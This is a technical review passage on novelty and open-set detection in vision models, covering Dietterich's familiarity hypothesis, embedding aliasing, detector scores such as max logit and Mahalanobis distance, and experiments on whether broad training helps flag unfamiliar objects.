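# Novelty detection in vision models: does broad training give unfamiliar objects and combinations their own representations?

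## What it means for a vision system to represent something new

Novelty detection is the task of recognizing that an input belongs to none of the categories a system already handles. In computer vision, the typical case is an image of an object whose category was missing from the training data, such as an uncatalogued insect in a stream sample or an unfamiliar vehicle in front of an automated car. Engineers want the system to flag these cases because an ordinary image classifier assigns every object to one of its known categories.

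One proposed remedy is to train on far more varied images. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, made the case for this in *AI in Open Worlds* (2024), a lecture at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. He proposed training "on all the data we can find", plus synthetic images and artificial variations such as rotations and simulated snow. His example was the Onewheel, an electric board that balances its rider on a single wheel. He argued that a Onewheel will still be novel to the resulting model, but the model should have the right features to represent it and so to separate it from all known objects. He repeated the claim almost word for word in a later talk, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), where he also warned that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty.

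Dietterich gave his reasons more fully in a comment on the forum LessWrong, replying to a September 2024 post. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* argued that engineers could prove a self-driving car safe, given formal rules for safe driving and known failure rates for the sensors. Dietterich answered that this style of engineering works well for failing brakes and engines but much less well for perception, where the system has to measure its own uncertainty. He regards ordinary noise in situations like those in the training data as a solved problem, but not uncertainty that comes from gaps in the training data, including novelty. He wrote that novelty detectors need a representation that already separates the unknown from the known, and that flexible density estimators (statistical models of where the known data lie) can then detect novelty. He thinks it is impossible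 to guarantee such a representation, and that the best anyone can do is capture all the known variability of the environment. He called vision foundation models a practical way to pursue that. In a second comment, he wrote that the approach would "greatly improve the ability of systems to detect novelty".

The post's author agreed that nobody can prove safety in an open world in general, and added "modulo assumptions" to the title at Dietterich's suggestion. He or she still held that the objection does not rule out the narrower goal of a car that does not cause accidents. Other commenters argued about whether the driving rules covered pedestrians. Nobody in the thread disputed the point about foundation models, but this is weak support for it because nobody offered data on it either.

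Dietterich's comment contains two claims: that broad training gives new things distinct representations, and that existing detectors will find the novelty once the representations are distinct. Either claim could be false even if the other is true.

### Encoders, embeddings and logits

The encoder is the part of a vision model that turns an image into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. The list is the image's embedding, and it helps to picture it as a point in a space with one axis for each number. In a classifier, a final layer then computes from the embedding a raw score, or logit, for each category on its list. Dietterich writes the logit for category k as

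ℓₖ(z) = Σⱼ wⱼₖ zⱼ

where z is the embedding, zⱼ is its j-th number, and wⱼₖ is the weight that number carries as evidence for category k. To get probabilities, the classifier exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so the probabilities over the known categories always add up to one. Give a cat-and-dog classifier a picture of an elephant and the output is some mixture of cat and dog, with nothing left over for "neither".

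A foundation model is a model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. The term comes from a Stanford report, according to the podcast Practical AI. Well-known examples in vision are CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images paired with text, and DINO, which learns from images alone. Engineers often build something small on top of such a model's encoder and leave the encoder unchanged, in which case it is called a frozen encoder.

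### Aliasing

Suppose we describe an animal's face with two numbers, the length of its snout and whether it has a trunk (1) or not (0). A cat is (1, 0), a dog is (3, 0) and an elephant is (3, 1). If we train a classifier only on cats and dogs, snout length separates them perfectly and the trunk number never changes, so training can easily produce an encoder that keeps the first number and drops the second. The cat's embedding is then 1, and the dog and the elephant both have the embedding 3.

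Aliasing occurs when an encoder gives a new input an embedding that is the same as, or hard to distinguish from, that of a familiar input. Suppose a detector computes a novelty score s(z) from the embedding z. If a new input, such as an elephant, has the same z as a familiar dog, both get the same score for any function s, so any threshold that flags the elephant also flags the dog. Another sensor or encoder might help, but a better detector on the same embedding cannot.

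Real encoders output long lists of decimals, so they rarely give a new object exactly the same embedding as a familiar one. In practice, the problem is overlap. If an elephant's trunk shifts the embedding by 0.01 in a direction where ordinary dogs already vary by 0.1, even the best possible detector does little better than guessing.

If the encoder instead keeps both numbers, the elephant sits at (3, 1), where there are no cats or dogs, so it can be separated from them. But this alone doesn't flag the elephant as unfamiliar. If the classifier's weights ignore the trunk number, it still outputs "dog" with the same confidence as before. To flag the elephant, somebody has to add a detector that responds to the difference.

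The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also tells engineers that a system can detect a new object only if it maps the object to an internal representation different from those of known objects. The report calls deep learning systems "lazy". Supervised classifiers learn only the features that tell their classes apart, and self-supervised models, which train without human labels, learn the features that capture how the training images vary. If a new class differs from the old ones along a direction that never varied in training, as trunks never varied among the cats and dogs, the embedding doesn't reflect the difference. Diverse training data makes such directions rarer but may not remove them all, and according to the report, nobody can check before deployment whether the data covered the directions that will matter. *Making Machine Learning Safer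 in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) identifies Dietterich as a member of the committee that wrote the report, so the report is closer to a longer version of his argument than to independent support for it.

In the lecture, Dietterich drew four regions. The first holds whatever the task requires. The *modeled universe* is everything the system's features can represent, and the *known universe* is everything its designer knows of. The *possible universe* surrounds these regions and has no evident boundary. In a narrow system, such as a supervised classifier, the modeled universe is no larger than the task. He argued that with foundation models it becomes nearly identical to the known universe, but added that what these models have learned may be unreliable.

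This picture does not fully support the Onewheel claim. A truly novel object lies outside the set of known objects, and features that cover that set need not cover anything beyond it. The claim holds if the new object is a new arrangement of old features. That is quite plausible for a Onewheel, which combines a plank, a fat wheel and a person standing sideways, all familiar from other images. But the argument gives no reason to expect success with an object whose distinguishing characteristic never varied in the training images.

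### What counts as new

A novel category is a kind of object absent from the training data, or from the set of classes that the task counts as known. Dietterich's group ran into the problem with freshwater insects, which biologists count to judge the health of streams. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa, and the group trained a classifier that named them with about 90 per cent accuracy. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect and the world about 76,000, and a field sample also contains leaves and trash. A simple estimate in 2011 gave an equal error rate of 20 per cent for telling novel specimens from the 54 known taxa, meaning that the threshold that balanced the two kinds of error would miss 20 per cent of novel specimens and wrongly flag 20 per cent of known ones. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was not usable without a solution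 to the novel-category problem. Dietterich's seminar abstract for *The Familiarity Hypothesis* describes the set of possible categories in such applications as open, and "open-set recognition" has become a common name for the subject.

A novel combination consists of familiar objects, parts or attributes that never appeared together in training. For a model trained on cats, dogs and elephants, an animal with a cat's short snout and a trunk would be a novel combination, because the model has seen each feature but never both in one animal. If an encoder builds each embedding as a sum of one vector for each concept, a structure called linear factorization, it can give such an animal its own embedding without any training example, but encoders don't necessarily work this way. Singh, in *Side-Information Guided Open-World Novelty Detection*, lists unseen object classes and unseen scene configurations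 as separate conditions that deployed vision systems face.

Whether something is a new category or a new combination depends partly on how it is described. The Onewheel is a new category on a list of vehicle types, but a new combination when described in terms of boards, wheels and riders. The distinction still matters when testing a model, because a researcher can withhold a combination from training while keeping every ingredient in, and any failure must then come from how the model combines ingredients it has already seen.

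With foundation models, "new" can mean new to the task or new to the encoder. Suppose a researcher uses a frozen encoder to build a classifier for six of a dataset's ten categories and treats the other four as novel. Those four are new to the task but probably not to the encoder, whose training images may number in the hundreds of millions and come largely from the web. If the detector succeeds, it shows that the encoder separates categories it probably had ample opportunity to learn to separate. That is often what an engineer needs, since a car's list of object types will always be shorter than the contents of the web, but it does not show what happens to an object that was also missing from the encoder's training. The Onewheel has been on sale for about a decade and photographs of it are easy to find online, so an encoder trained on web images today was very likely trained on some of them.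 Dietterich's statement that a Onewheel "will still be novel" could be meant in either sense.

### From embedding to alarm

A detector begins by computing a score from the embedding. Three scores come up throughout the literature.

The *max logit score* is the highest logit over the known classes:

L(z) = maxₖ ℓₖ(z)

The score measures how strongly an image resembles something known, so a low score is a sign of novelty. It reflects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of strange ones. Dietterich calls this idea the familiarity hypothesis.

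The *nearest-neighbour distance* ignores the classifier and looks for the closest stored embedding of a known image:

N(z) = minᵢ ‖z − zᵢ‖

Here the zᵢ are the stored embeddings, and a high value is a sign of novelty. Some versions average over the k closest points, so that one unusual stored image has less effect on the result.

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an embedding lies from the average of known embeddings, scaled by how much they vary in each direction:

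M(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Here μ is the average of the known embeddings, and C is their covariance matrix, which records how they spread out. When the numbers in the embedding vary independently, the formula amounts to dividing each number's difference from the average by that number's standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. Researchers often compute an average for each class and take the smallest distance. All of these scores work on a frozen encoder. For instance, *Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) applies Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores to three frozen encoders, including CLIP's.

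The scores can disagree badly about the same embeddings. For example, suppose the encoder that keeps both snout and trunk has stored three dogs with snout lengths 2.5, 3 and 3.5 and three cats with 0.5, 1 and 1.5, all with trunk 0. The dog logit is the snout length minus 2, and the cat logit is 2 minus the snout length (a constant term added to Dietterich's formula). The trunk number gets no weight because it never varied in training. Within each species, the snout lengths have a standard deviation of 0.5. The trunk numbers have a standard deviation of zero, so we use a minimum of 0.1 to avoid dividing by zero. Three new images then score as follows.

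| New image | Embedding | Max logit (low = novel) | Nearest-neighbour distance (high = novel) | Mahalanobis distance (high = novel) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary dog | (2.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Long-snouted dog | (4.7, 0) | 2.7 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Elephant | (3, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 |

The elephant scores as more familiar than the ordinary dog on max logit, and as less novel than the long-snouted dog on nearest-neighbour distance. It scores as the most novel only on Mahalanobis distance, and that result depends on the arbitrary floor. Raising the floor to 0.5 lowers the elephant's score to 2, below the long-snouted dog's 3.4.

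The usual summary of such rankings is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen novel image scores as more novel than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In this example, the elephant is compared with each of the two dogs. Max logit and nearest-neighbour distance each rank one of the two pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5, while Mahalanobis distance ranks both correctly, for an AUROC of 1. With the encoder that keeps only snout length, the elephant lands exactly on a stored dog and both distances fall to zero. The elephant then ranks as more familiar than either real dog, so the AUROC for both distance scores is 0.

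A poor AUROC does not by itself show aliasing, because the detector may be at fault. A good AUROC is more informative, because a function of the embedding can reliably separate new from old only if their embeddings differ. However, that difference may come from the background or the camera and have nothing to do with the object.

Even a system that ranks objects well by novelty must still compare each object's score with a cut-off to decide which ones to flag, a step that the Future of Life Institute describes in an account of Dietterich's work. If a car's camera picks out 10,000 familiar objects for every novel one, a cut-off that wrongly flags one familiar object in a hundred produces 100 false alarms for each novel object. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 could easily have that error rate. Choosing the cut-off is also difficult. The National Academies committee points out that collecting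 novel examples is paradoxical, since anyone who has them will usually want to train on them, after which they are no longer novel. Engineers can hold some back for testing, but they then have to assume that these resemble the novel objects the system will meet, and they cannot test that assumption before the system is in use.

Researchers can also bypass the detector and train a probe, a small classifier that uses the embeddings to tell new objects from old ones. If the probe succeeds, the embeddings contain information that distinguishes the two. But the probe learns from labelled examples of the new objects, which a detector on the road doesn't have. The evidence therefore has to show both whether the encoder gives a new object or combination an embedding distinct from those of familiar things, and whether a detector can flag it without having learned from examples of it.

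## Experiments on small image classifiers

Even a modest error rate can produce mostly false alarms when few specimens are novel, as the freshwater-insect classifier illustrates. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 specimens in a stream sample belong to taxa outside the classifier's 54. A detector with the 20 per cent equal error rate estimated in 2011 would catch 80 of them, but it would also flag 180 of the 900 familiar specimens. More than two thirds of the flagged specimens would therefore come from taxa the classifier already covers. Dietterich (2021) still listed the problem as unsolved a decade later in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*.

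An equal error rate of 20 per cent corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88 if the scores of known and novel specimens follow bell curves of the same width. Dietterich considered the classifier unusable at that error rate, so 0.88 is a rough benchmark for the neural networks that came next.

### Why novel images are not outliers

Engineers used to treat the detection of new categories as a search for outliers. The textbook example is Ronald Fisher's iris data, which records petal and sepal sizes for three species. A detector built on *versicolor* and *virginica* easily identifies *setosa*, whose petals are much shorter, as an outlier. This works because a botanist had already chosen to measure petals. In a neural network, training determines which features are measured, and a classifier's training favours features that separate the known classes.

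Dietterich and Alex Guyer looked at where novel images end up in such a network. They trained it on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of thumbnail-sized colour photographs, and kept the other four as novel. Each of the 384 numbers in the network's embedding is the activation of one learned feature, meaning how strongly that feature responds to the image. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the six known classes formed separate clusters around the edge. Most novel images lay in the middle, and the rest fell among the known ones. An outlier detector is therefore poorly suited to finding them, because it searches for points on the fringe.

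The novel images also had lower activations. On average, about ten features exceeded an activation of 1 on a known image, compared with about six on a novel one. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports the same tendency in a different network, where embeddings of novel images lay closer to zero. A plausible reason is that training pushes the known classes away from zero and from each other, but does not push images it didn't include.

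Novel images don't always have smaller embeddings, however. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, point out that an earlier detector, PostMax, relied on novel images having larger ones. They see no consistent rule across networks, and even within one network some known classes have smaller embeddings than the novel images and others have larger ones.

### The familiarity hypothesis

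Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis in 2022 to explain why max logit works as well as it does. If they are right, a cat-and-dog classifier gives an elephant low logits because the elephant's head doesn't activate the features for cat and dog faces, and the trunk and tusks have little effect on the logits.

Some of the weights in a logit are negative, so an unfamiliar trunk could have activated features that count against both "cat" and "dog". The low logit would then have reflected something new in the image.

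To find out which effect dominates, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which annotators have traced the outline of each object. They treated eight classes, including dogs, trains and potted plants, as known, and seven, including cats, cars and sofas, as novel. Only 3,794 photographs were suitable, so for training they added 295,434 from matching classes in ImageNet, a much larger labelled collection. They then made a copy of each photograph with the object heavily blurred and the background intact, and compared the activations for the two versions. Any feature whose activation changed had to depend at least partly on the object. A feature whose activation did not change might still depend on the object, because the blurred object kept its outline and some features might respond only to outlines.

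They called a feature a presence feature for a class if blurring the object lowered the feature's average activation, and an absence feature if blurring raised it. Each feature also has a positive or negative weight for the class, which makes four types. The table shows how much each type lowered the logit of image 838, compared with the average known image of the same predicted class. Image 838 had the lowest max logit of all 857 novel images.

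| | Positive weight (counts for the class) | Negative weight (counts against it) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence feature | 6.232 | 0.130 |
| Absence feature | 0.050 | 1.114 |

A presence feature with a positive weight might detect a snout and count towards "dog". An absence feature with a negative weight might activate when there is no snout and count against "dog". Both lower the logit when familiar parts are missing, and together they account for about 98 per cent of the drop. If image 838 had scored low because its object strongly activated features that count against the class, the entry of 0.130 should have been much larger.

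Image 838 is an extreme case, but the pattern held across the whole set. Presence features with positive weights accounted for nearly all the variation in max logit among the novel images. Some novel images at the other end of the ranking activated these features more strongly than the average known image did, so they were mistaken for familiar ones. Dietterich later reported similar results for vision transformers, a newer type of network.

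This evidence has two gaps. Dietterich and Guyer sorted the features by blurring known objects, so a feature that responds to trunks and that no dog ever activates would count as neutral for "dog" and be left out of the table. They reported that their conclusions held when they reduced the cut-off for "neutral" to zero. The larger gap is that the analysis breaks down a logit, and a feature whose classifier weight is near zero adds almost nothing to the logit, however strongly it responds to tusks. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how max logit works, but it cannot show whether the embedding also represented the tusks.

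### Testing the hypothesis

If max logit works by detecting the familiar features of each class, it should outperform the version of Mahalanobis distance that Dietterich and Guyer tested, which applies the same feature weights to all classes. They compared the two methods on five benchmarks, along with DICE, which sets 90 per cent of the classifier's weights to zero, including all the negative ones.

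| Benchmark (known / novel classes) | Max logit AUROC | DICE AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (6 / 4) | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 (10 / 10) | 0.757 | 0.738 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette (6 / 4) | 0.814 | 0.771 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easy (1,000 / 1,000) | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, hard (1,000 / 1,000) | 0.732 | 0.733 | 0.515 |

Max logit outperformed Mahalanobis distance by a wide margin in every comparison. The DICE column is arguably better evidence for the hypothesis, because the method performed almost as well without negative weights, even though nothing in an image could then count against a class. Even so, only the CIFAR-10 result reaches the 0.88 yardstick.

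Despite these weak results, Mahalanobis distance can work well in other settings. In the 2021 lecture, Dietterich described a test with CIFAR-10 as the known data and photographs of house numbers as the novel data, in which Mahalanobis distance scored 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the classifier's top probability. Images from a different collection differ in many ways besides their subject, and a measure that uses every feature can benefit from those differences. The encoder matters too, since Mahalanobis distance has produced strong results on embeddings from DINOv3, a far more broadly trained model.

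The hypothesis also implies that hiding part of a familiar object should make it look novel. When Dietterich and Guyer compared ordinary PASCAL images of known and novel classes, the AUROC was 0.671. When they blurred the known objects and left the novel ones sharp, it fell to 0.540, close to chance. This fits the hypothesis, but there is another possible explanation. A heavily blurred dog is a strange image, so a detector that responded to strangeness might flag it too.

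Dietterich illustrates a different kind of failure with an untested thought experiment about an elephant with wings. The elephant's usual features are all present, so the elephant logit stays high and the classifier labels the animal an elephant. The wings make almost no difference because that logit depends very little on features that respond to wings. The example matters for novel combinations, in which every part is familiar and none of the usual features need be missing. Even an encoder that represented the wings perfectly would not help if the detector used only the highest logit. Dietterich concludes that detecting such cases requires distances, or a model of which features occur together.

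By the same reasoning, a novel object next to a familiar one would go undetected, because the familiar object activates its own features and keeps the image's highest logit high. Dietterich and Guyer suggested finding the objects in the image first and scoring each separately. Part of the problem remains, because the object finder would have to detect objects it has no category for. They also suggested looking for regions that seem to contain something of interest but activate few learned features, though they did not build such a detector.

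### Training on eighty extra classes

Dietterich and Guyer's remaining prediction was that training on additional classes would improve novelty detection. Their experiment is an early, small-scale test of the case for foundation models. They randomly picked ten known classes and ten novel ones from CIFAR-100, which has thumbnails like CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes. One network trained on the ten known classes alone, and another on those ten plus the remaining 80. Neither trained on the novel classes, and the novelty score for both was the highest logit among the ten known classes. The extra classes could therefore help only by changing the features and the weights on those features. Over five repetitions, the average AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886 with the extra classes.

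This is a big improvement, achieved without any examples of the classes to be flagged. But it doesn't mean that the novel images had acquired distinct representations. They still activated fewer features than the known images did. And detection by Mahalanobis distance, which should have benefited if the novel images had moved to a region of their own, improved only from 0.540 to 0.588 with the extra classes.

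A better explanation may be that the familiar features became more specific. A novel furry animal will activate a feature that responds to fur in general, but probably not one that responds only to the fur of one known animal. Dietterich and Guyer counted how often each feature was active, using the 60th percentile of activations as the cut-off. In the ten-class network, most features were active on 30 to 50 per cent of known images, and none on fewer than 20 per cent. In the 90-class network, many features were active much less often, and five of them on no more than 2 per cent of images. This explanation is incomplete, because another 20 features became active on at least 70 per cent of images, and Dietterich and Guyer could not say how the classifier used them.

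Broader training clearly helped the detector, but apparently more by sharpening the representation of known objects than by giving novel objects their own. Dietterich later described a different mechanism for the Onewheel. The evidence against that mechanism is not conclusive, because a poor Mahalanobis result may reflect a weakness in the score itself. A probe trained on the embeddings of both networks would have helped settle this, but Dietterich and Guyer did not report one.

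The larger network also had nine times as many training images and classes, so the gain may be partly due to the extra images rather than the extra classes. The classes in CIFAR-100 come in groups of five, such as bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves. With a random split, a novel class would have on average about three members of its group among the 80 extra classes. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about novel objects with close relatives in the training data than about objects with none.

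Dietterich and Guyer compared the limits of their networks to those of kittens in a 1970 experiment by Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper. From the age of two weeks to five months, the kittens lived in surroundings with either only vertical or only horizontal stripes. Afterwards they were nearly blind to lines in the other direction. When an experimenter shook a rod upright, only the cat raised with vertical stripes ran to play with it, and when the experimenter held the rod level, only the other cat did. Dietterich and Guyer suggested that deep networks may likewise detect only the kinds of variation that were present in training.

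The analogy illustrates aliasing well, but it probably overstates the problem. The kittens had missed a basic kind of visual input. Photographs of six kinds of object, however, expose a network to edges in every direction and many colours and textures, and most novel objects are made up of these same features. The kittens' deficit also limited what they could see at all, while the familiarity hypothesis is about which features affect the score.

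### Was the embedding or the detector at fault?

Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, measured how much information about novelty a classifier's embeddings contained. Garrepalli, whom Dietterich co-supervised, trained one classifier on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and another on 80 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. He then trained an "oracle", a probe that learns to tell known images from novel ones using labelled embeddings of both. A real detector has no labelled novel images to learn from. If the oracle succeeds where a detector such as max logit fails, the embeddings contained the information and the detector did not use it.

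He also trained a second encoder on all the classes, including the novel ones, and ran the oracle on its embeddings. This estimates what the same type of network could achieve if the novel classes had also shaped its features. Finally, he repeated everything with a hybrid network, which had to reconstruct the original image from the embedding as well as classify it, so training favored keeping details that a classifier could discard. The table gives the AUROC for the version of the oracle that only distinguishes "known" from "novel".

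| Network and dataset | Max logit | Oracle, encoder trained on known classes | Oracle, encoder trained on all classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.776 | 0.905 | 0.987 |
| Hybrid, CIFAR-10 | 0.787 | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| Ordinary classifier, CIFAR-100 | 0.717 | 0.789 | 0.809 |
| Hybrid, CIFAR-100 | 0.724 | 0.825 | 0.845 |

For the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, both the scoring method and the encoder limited detection. The oracle gained 0.129 over max logit with the same embeddings, and a better encoder would have added another 0.082. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding gains were 0.072 and 0.020. Two standard outlier detectors, Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor, scored 0.51 and 0.44 on the ordinary CIFAR-100 embeddings, no better than guessing, even though those embeddings contained useful information that the oracle could use.

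The hybrid network on CIFAR-10 shows most clearly that better representations of novel objects can do almost nothing for detection. Adding reconstruction raised the oracle's score from 0.905 to 0.983, so the embeddings separated known from novel images almost perfectly. Max logit improved only from 0.776 to 0.787 because it did not use the additional information. Dietterich cautions that Garrepalli used labelled test data to tune the balance between classification and reconstruction. This may have inflated the hybrid's scores, but it would hardly explain why the oracle gained so much more than max logit.

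The oracle is trained on examples of the same novel classes that it later has to recognize, so it can find whichever direction in the embedding separates those classes. A detector for unspecified novelty has no such examples to identify the direction in advance. The oracle can also miss information, since on CIFAR-100 a version that named the individual known classes did slightly better than the one in the table. The oracle therefore provides an estimate, possibly too low, of what better detectors could achieve, rather than the upper limit Garrepalli described.

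Garrepalli also concluded that detection gets harder as the number of known classes grows, because a novel object is then more likely to share features with at least one of them. Garrepalli's detector had to compare each image with all 80 classes. In the experiment where training on 80 extra classes made detection easier, those classes only shaped the encoder, and the detector still compared each image with ten known classes. Training the encoder on many classes while giving the detector a short list of known ones may therefore work well, and engineers typically use frozen foundation models this way.

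Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that a classifier needs small weights to keep features meant for other classes from affecting a class's logit, and that these weights also suppress the unusual activations that would reveal that an image is novel. In one large network, they compared known images of one ImageNet class with the novel images that the network most confidently assigned to that class. The average logits were 8.96 for the known images and 8.14 for the novel ones, too close to be of much use, although the embeddings were visibly different. Their score, COSTARR, compares both the raw and the weighted features with their averages for the class, then multiplies the result by the logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It gave the known images 0.647 and the novel ones 0.369.

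COSTARR beat max logit on all five networks tested, but the evidence is mixed for the proposed explanation, that small weights destroy information. If they did, the weighted features should score much lower than the raw ones. On one benchmark, with the same large network, the weighted features alone scored 0.807 and the raw features alone 0.809, on a measure that rewards both naming known images and rejecting novel ones. Max logit scored 0.706, so most of the loss on this network seems to come when the classifier adds all the weighted features into a single number. On ResNet-50, an older network, the weighted features alone scored far lower than the raw ones (0.365 against 0.681), as the explanation predicts.

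### Better classifiers and closer relatives

Much of the improvement in novelty detection during this period came from ordinary advances in classification. Vaze and colleagues trained three methods on the standard small benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting novel ones. They then improved a plain classifier with longer training, more artificial variation in the images and softened labels. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 novel ones, the AUROC rose from a published 0.577 to 0.827, and switching to max logit raised it to 0.830. The improved classifier matched or beat much more elaborate methods without any new photographs or classes. Some of the gain from the 80 extra CIFAR-100 classes may also have come from the network becoming a better classifier.

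Vaze and colleagues suggest that accurate classifiers also tend to have more trustworthy confidence scores, which makes low confidence a better sign of novelty. There is, however, a theoretical argument that a classifier's scores measure the wrong thing for this purpose. The correlation between accuracy and novelty detection was weaker among networks of different types trained on ImageNet, at 0.63 for easy novel classes and 0.88 for hard ones. One vision transformer detected novelty better than its accuracy would predict. But its developers had first trained it on a larger version of ImageNet that included the supposedly unseen classes, so those classes were new to the task but not to the encoder.

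The ImageNet tests also showed that detection depends more on how closely the novel classes resemble the known ones than on how many novel classes there are. Vaze and colleagues ranked possible novel classes by their distance from the known ones in ImageNet's tree of categories. Max logit scored 0.787 on the distant classes and 0.728 on the close ones. Increasing the number of randomly chosen novel classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the score by only about 0.006.

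Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, studied resemblance in more detail, using wildlife photographs. They trained one network on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species, then tested each on novel species at seven degrees of relatedness on the biological family tree, from members of the same genus to plants and fungi. Detection was hardest for the closest relatives, with an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. On the bell-curve assumption, the insect result corresponds to an equal error rate of about 31 per cent, which is worse than the 2011 estimate for the stream insects, though the novel species here were chosen to be harder. A novel species that looks like a known one activates the known one's features and gets a confident wrong name, which Lang and colleagues call the "familiarity trap".

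The ranking of the detectors also changed with distance. Max logit was best for close and moderately distant relatives, but disagreement among five separately trained networks worked better for the most distant ones. Nearest-neighbour distance performed worst at both extremes. Oddly, plants and fungi were harder to detect than animals from other groups, despite being more distant. Lang and colleagues think this may be because plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs, which would make plants partly familiar.

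They also trained networks on the same bird photographs with labels of different precision. Networks trained on species labels detected novelty better than those trained only on genus, family or order labels, even when the novel birds came from a different family or order. Since the photographs were the same, the advantage must have come from the finer labels. This supports the idea that the 80 extra classes helped by making features more specific, not just by adding images.

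Novelty detection can improve without a gain in accuracy, though. Lang and colleagues trained a network to name species while penalizing it for features that revealed broader groups, such as the family or order. The AUROC for detecting novel birds of the same genus as a known one rose from 0.680 to 0.699, with accuracy on known species essentially unchanged. As the penalty increased, detection improved and accuracy fell, until eventually both got worse. The method also made distant novelties harder to detect, so features that help with near novelties can hurt with distant ones.

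Lang and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch so that none could have learned about the novel species in earlier training. To start from an ImageNet encoder, they would have had to remove 269 wild-animal categories that might overlap with the test species.

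## Theory: when an unseen combination gets its own representation

The mathematics of training shows why a cat-dog classifier can end up without a trunk feature. A classifier learns by reducing its cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is −log p, where p is its probability for the correct class. The training algorithm works out how the loss changes with each number in the embedding and adjusts the encoder accordingly. For the j-th number, the rate of change is

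∂L/∂zⱼ = Σₖ (pₖ − tₖ) wⱼₖ

where pₖ is the classifier's probability for class k, tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and wⱼₖ is the feature's weight for class k. Suppose zⱼ responds to trunks and has the same weight for "cat" as for "dog". The differences pₖ − tₖ always add up to zero, so the whole sum is zero, and training neither strengthens nor repairs the trunk feature. It may survive by accident, perhaps because the network builds it from edges that it also uses for ears, but nothing in the loss protects it.

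Long training can go further and flatten such features. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) summarizes research on neural collapse, in which the embeddings of each class's training images converge towards a single point. With C classes, the points occupy only C − 1 dimensions, so a fully collapsed cat-dog classifier would put all its training images at two points on a line. Theorists have shown that this collapsed arrangement minimizes the cross-entropy loss under mild conditions.

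The effect of collapse on novelty detection is less clear, because the theorem describes training images and the encoder may place a novel image elsewhere. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites a finding that collapse makes novel inputs harder to separate. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) argues instead that compact, well-separated known classes generally overlap less with novel inputs, though the model often generalizes somewhat worse. Both could be right, because tight clusters make an image that falls outside them easier to detect but don't help if the encoder places an elephant inside the dog cluster.

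### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a classifier trained only on known classes cannot be expected to detect novelty, and that there is no simple fix. Their example is a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. If the airplane happens to contain a feature that separates dogs from cats, the classifier may confidently label it a cat or a dog, even though it looks nothing like either.

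An engineer wants to know whether an image comes from outside the known classes. A distance score instead measures how far the image's embedding is from known embeddings, and a logit score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label fits. Distance and uncertainty often go together with novelty, but not always.

The longer version of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), gives examples of both failures. Li and colleagues trained a network to 95 per cent accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks. Its embeddings of dogs fell almost entirely among those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Telling cats from vehicles had not required the details that distinguish cats from dogs. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.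 Familiar images can also produce uncertain predictions. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and logit scores separated these from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Like Garrepalli, Li and colleagues used an oracle with labelled novel images to estimate how much of the error came from the encoder. They also restricted Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best distinguished the novel images, which raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly all the gap to the oracle. But the directions that helped with one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so an engineer could not choose them in advance. Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, but their probe was linear, and a more flexible one might have reduced it.

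Their argument also affects Dietterich's expectation that flexible density estimators will detect novelty once the representation is good. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an embedding z is novel are

p(z | novel) / p(z | known) × the prior odds of novelty

A density estimator supplies only p(z | known). Novelty detection also depends on what the novel objects look like, which nobody knows. Li and colleagues modelled ImageNet embeddings as a set of bell-shaped clusters and gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike. The model fitted the known data increasingly poorly, but novelty detection improved throughout. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) derives a mechanism consistent with this result, and the worked example below shows a simple version of the problem.

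Adding an "anything else" class works only if its examples resemble the unfamiliar objects the network is later shown. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". The network then rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are more similar to porcupines.

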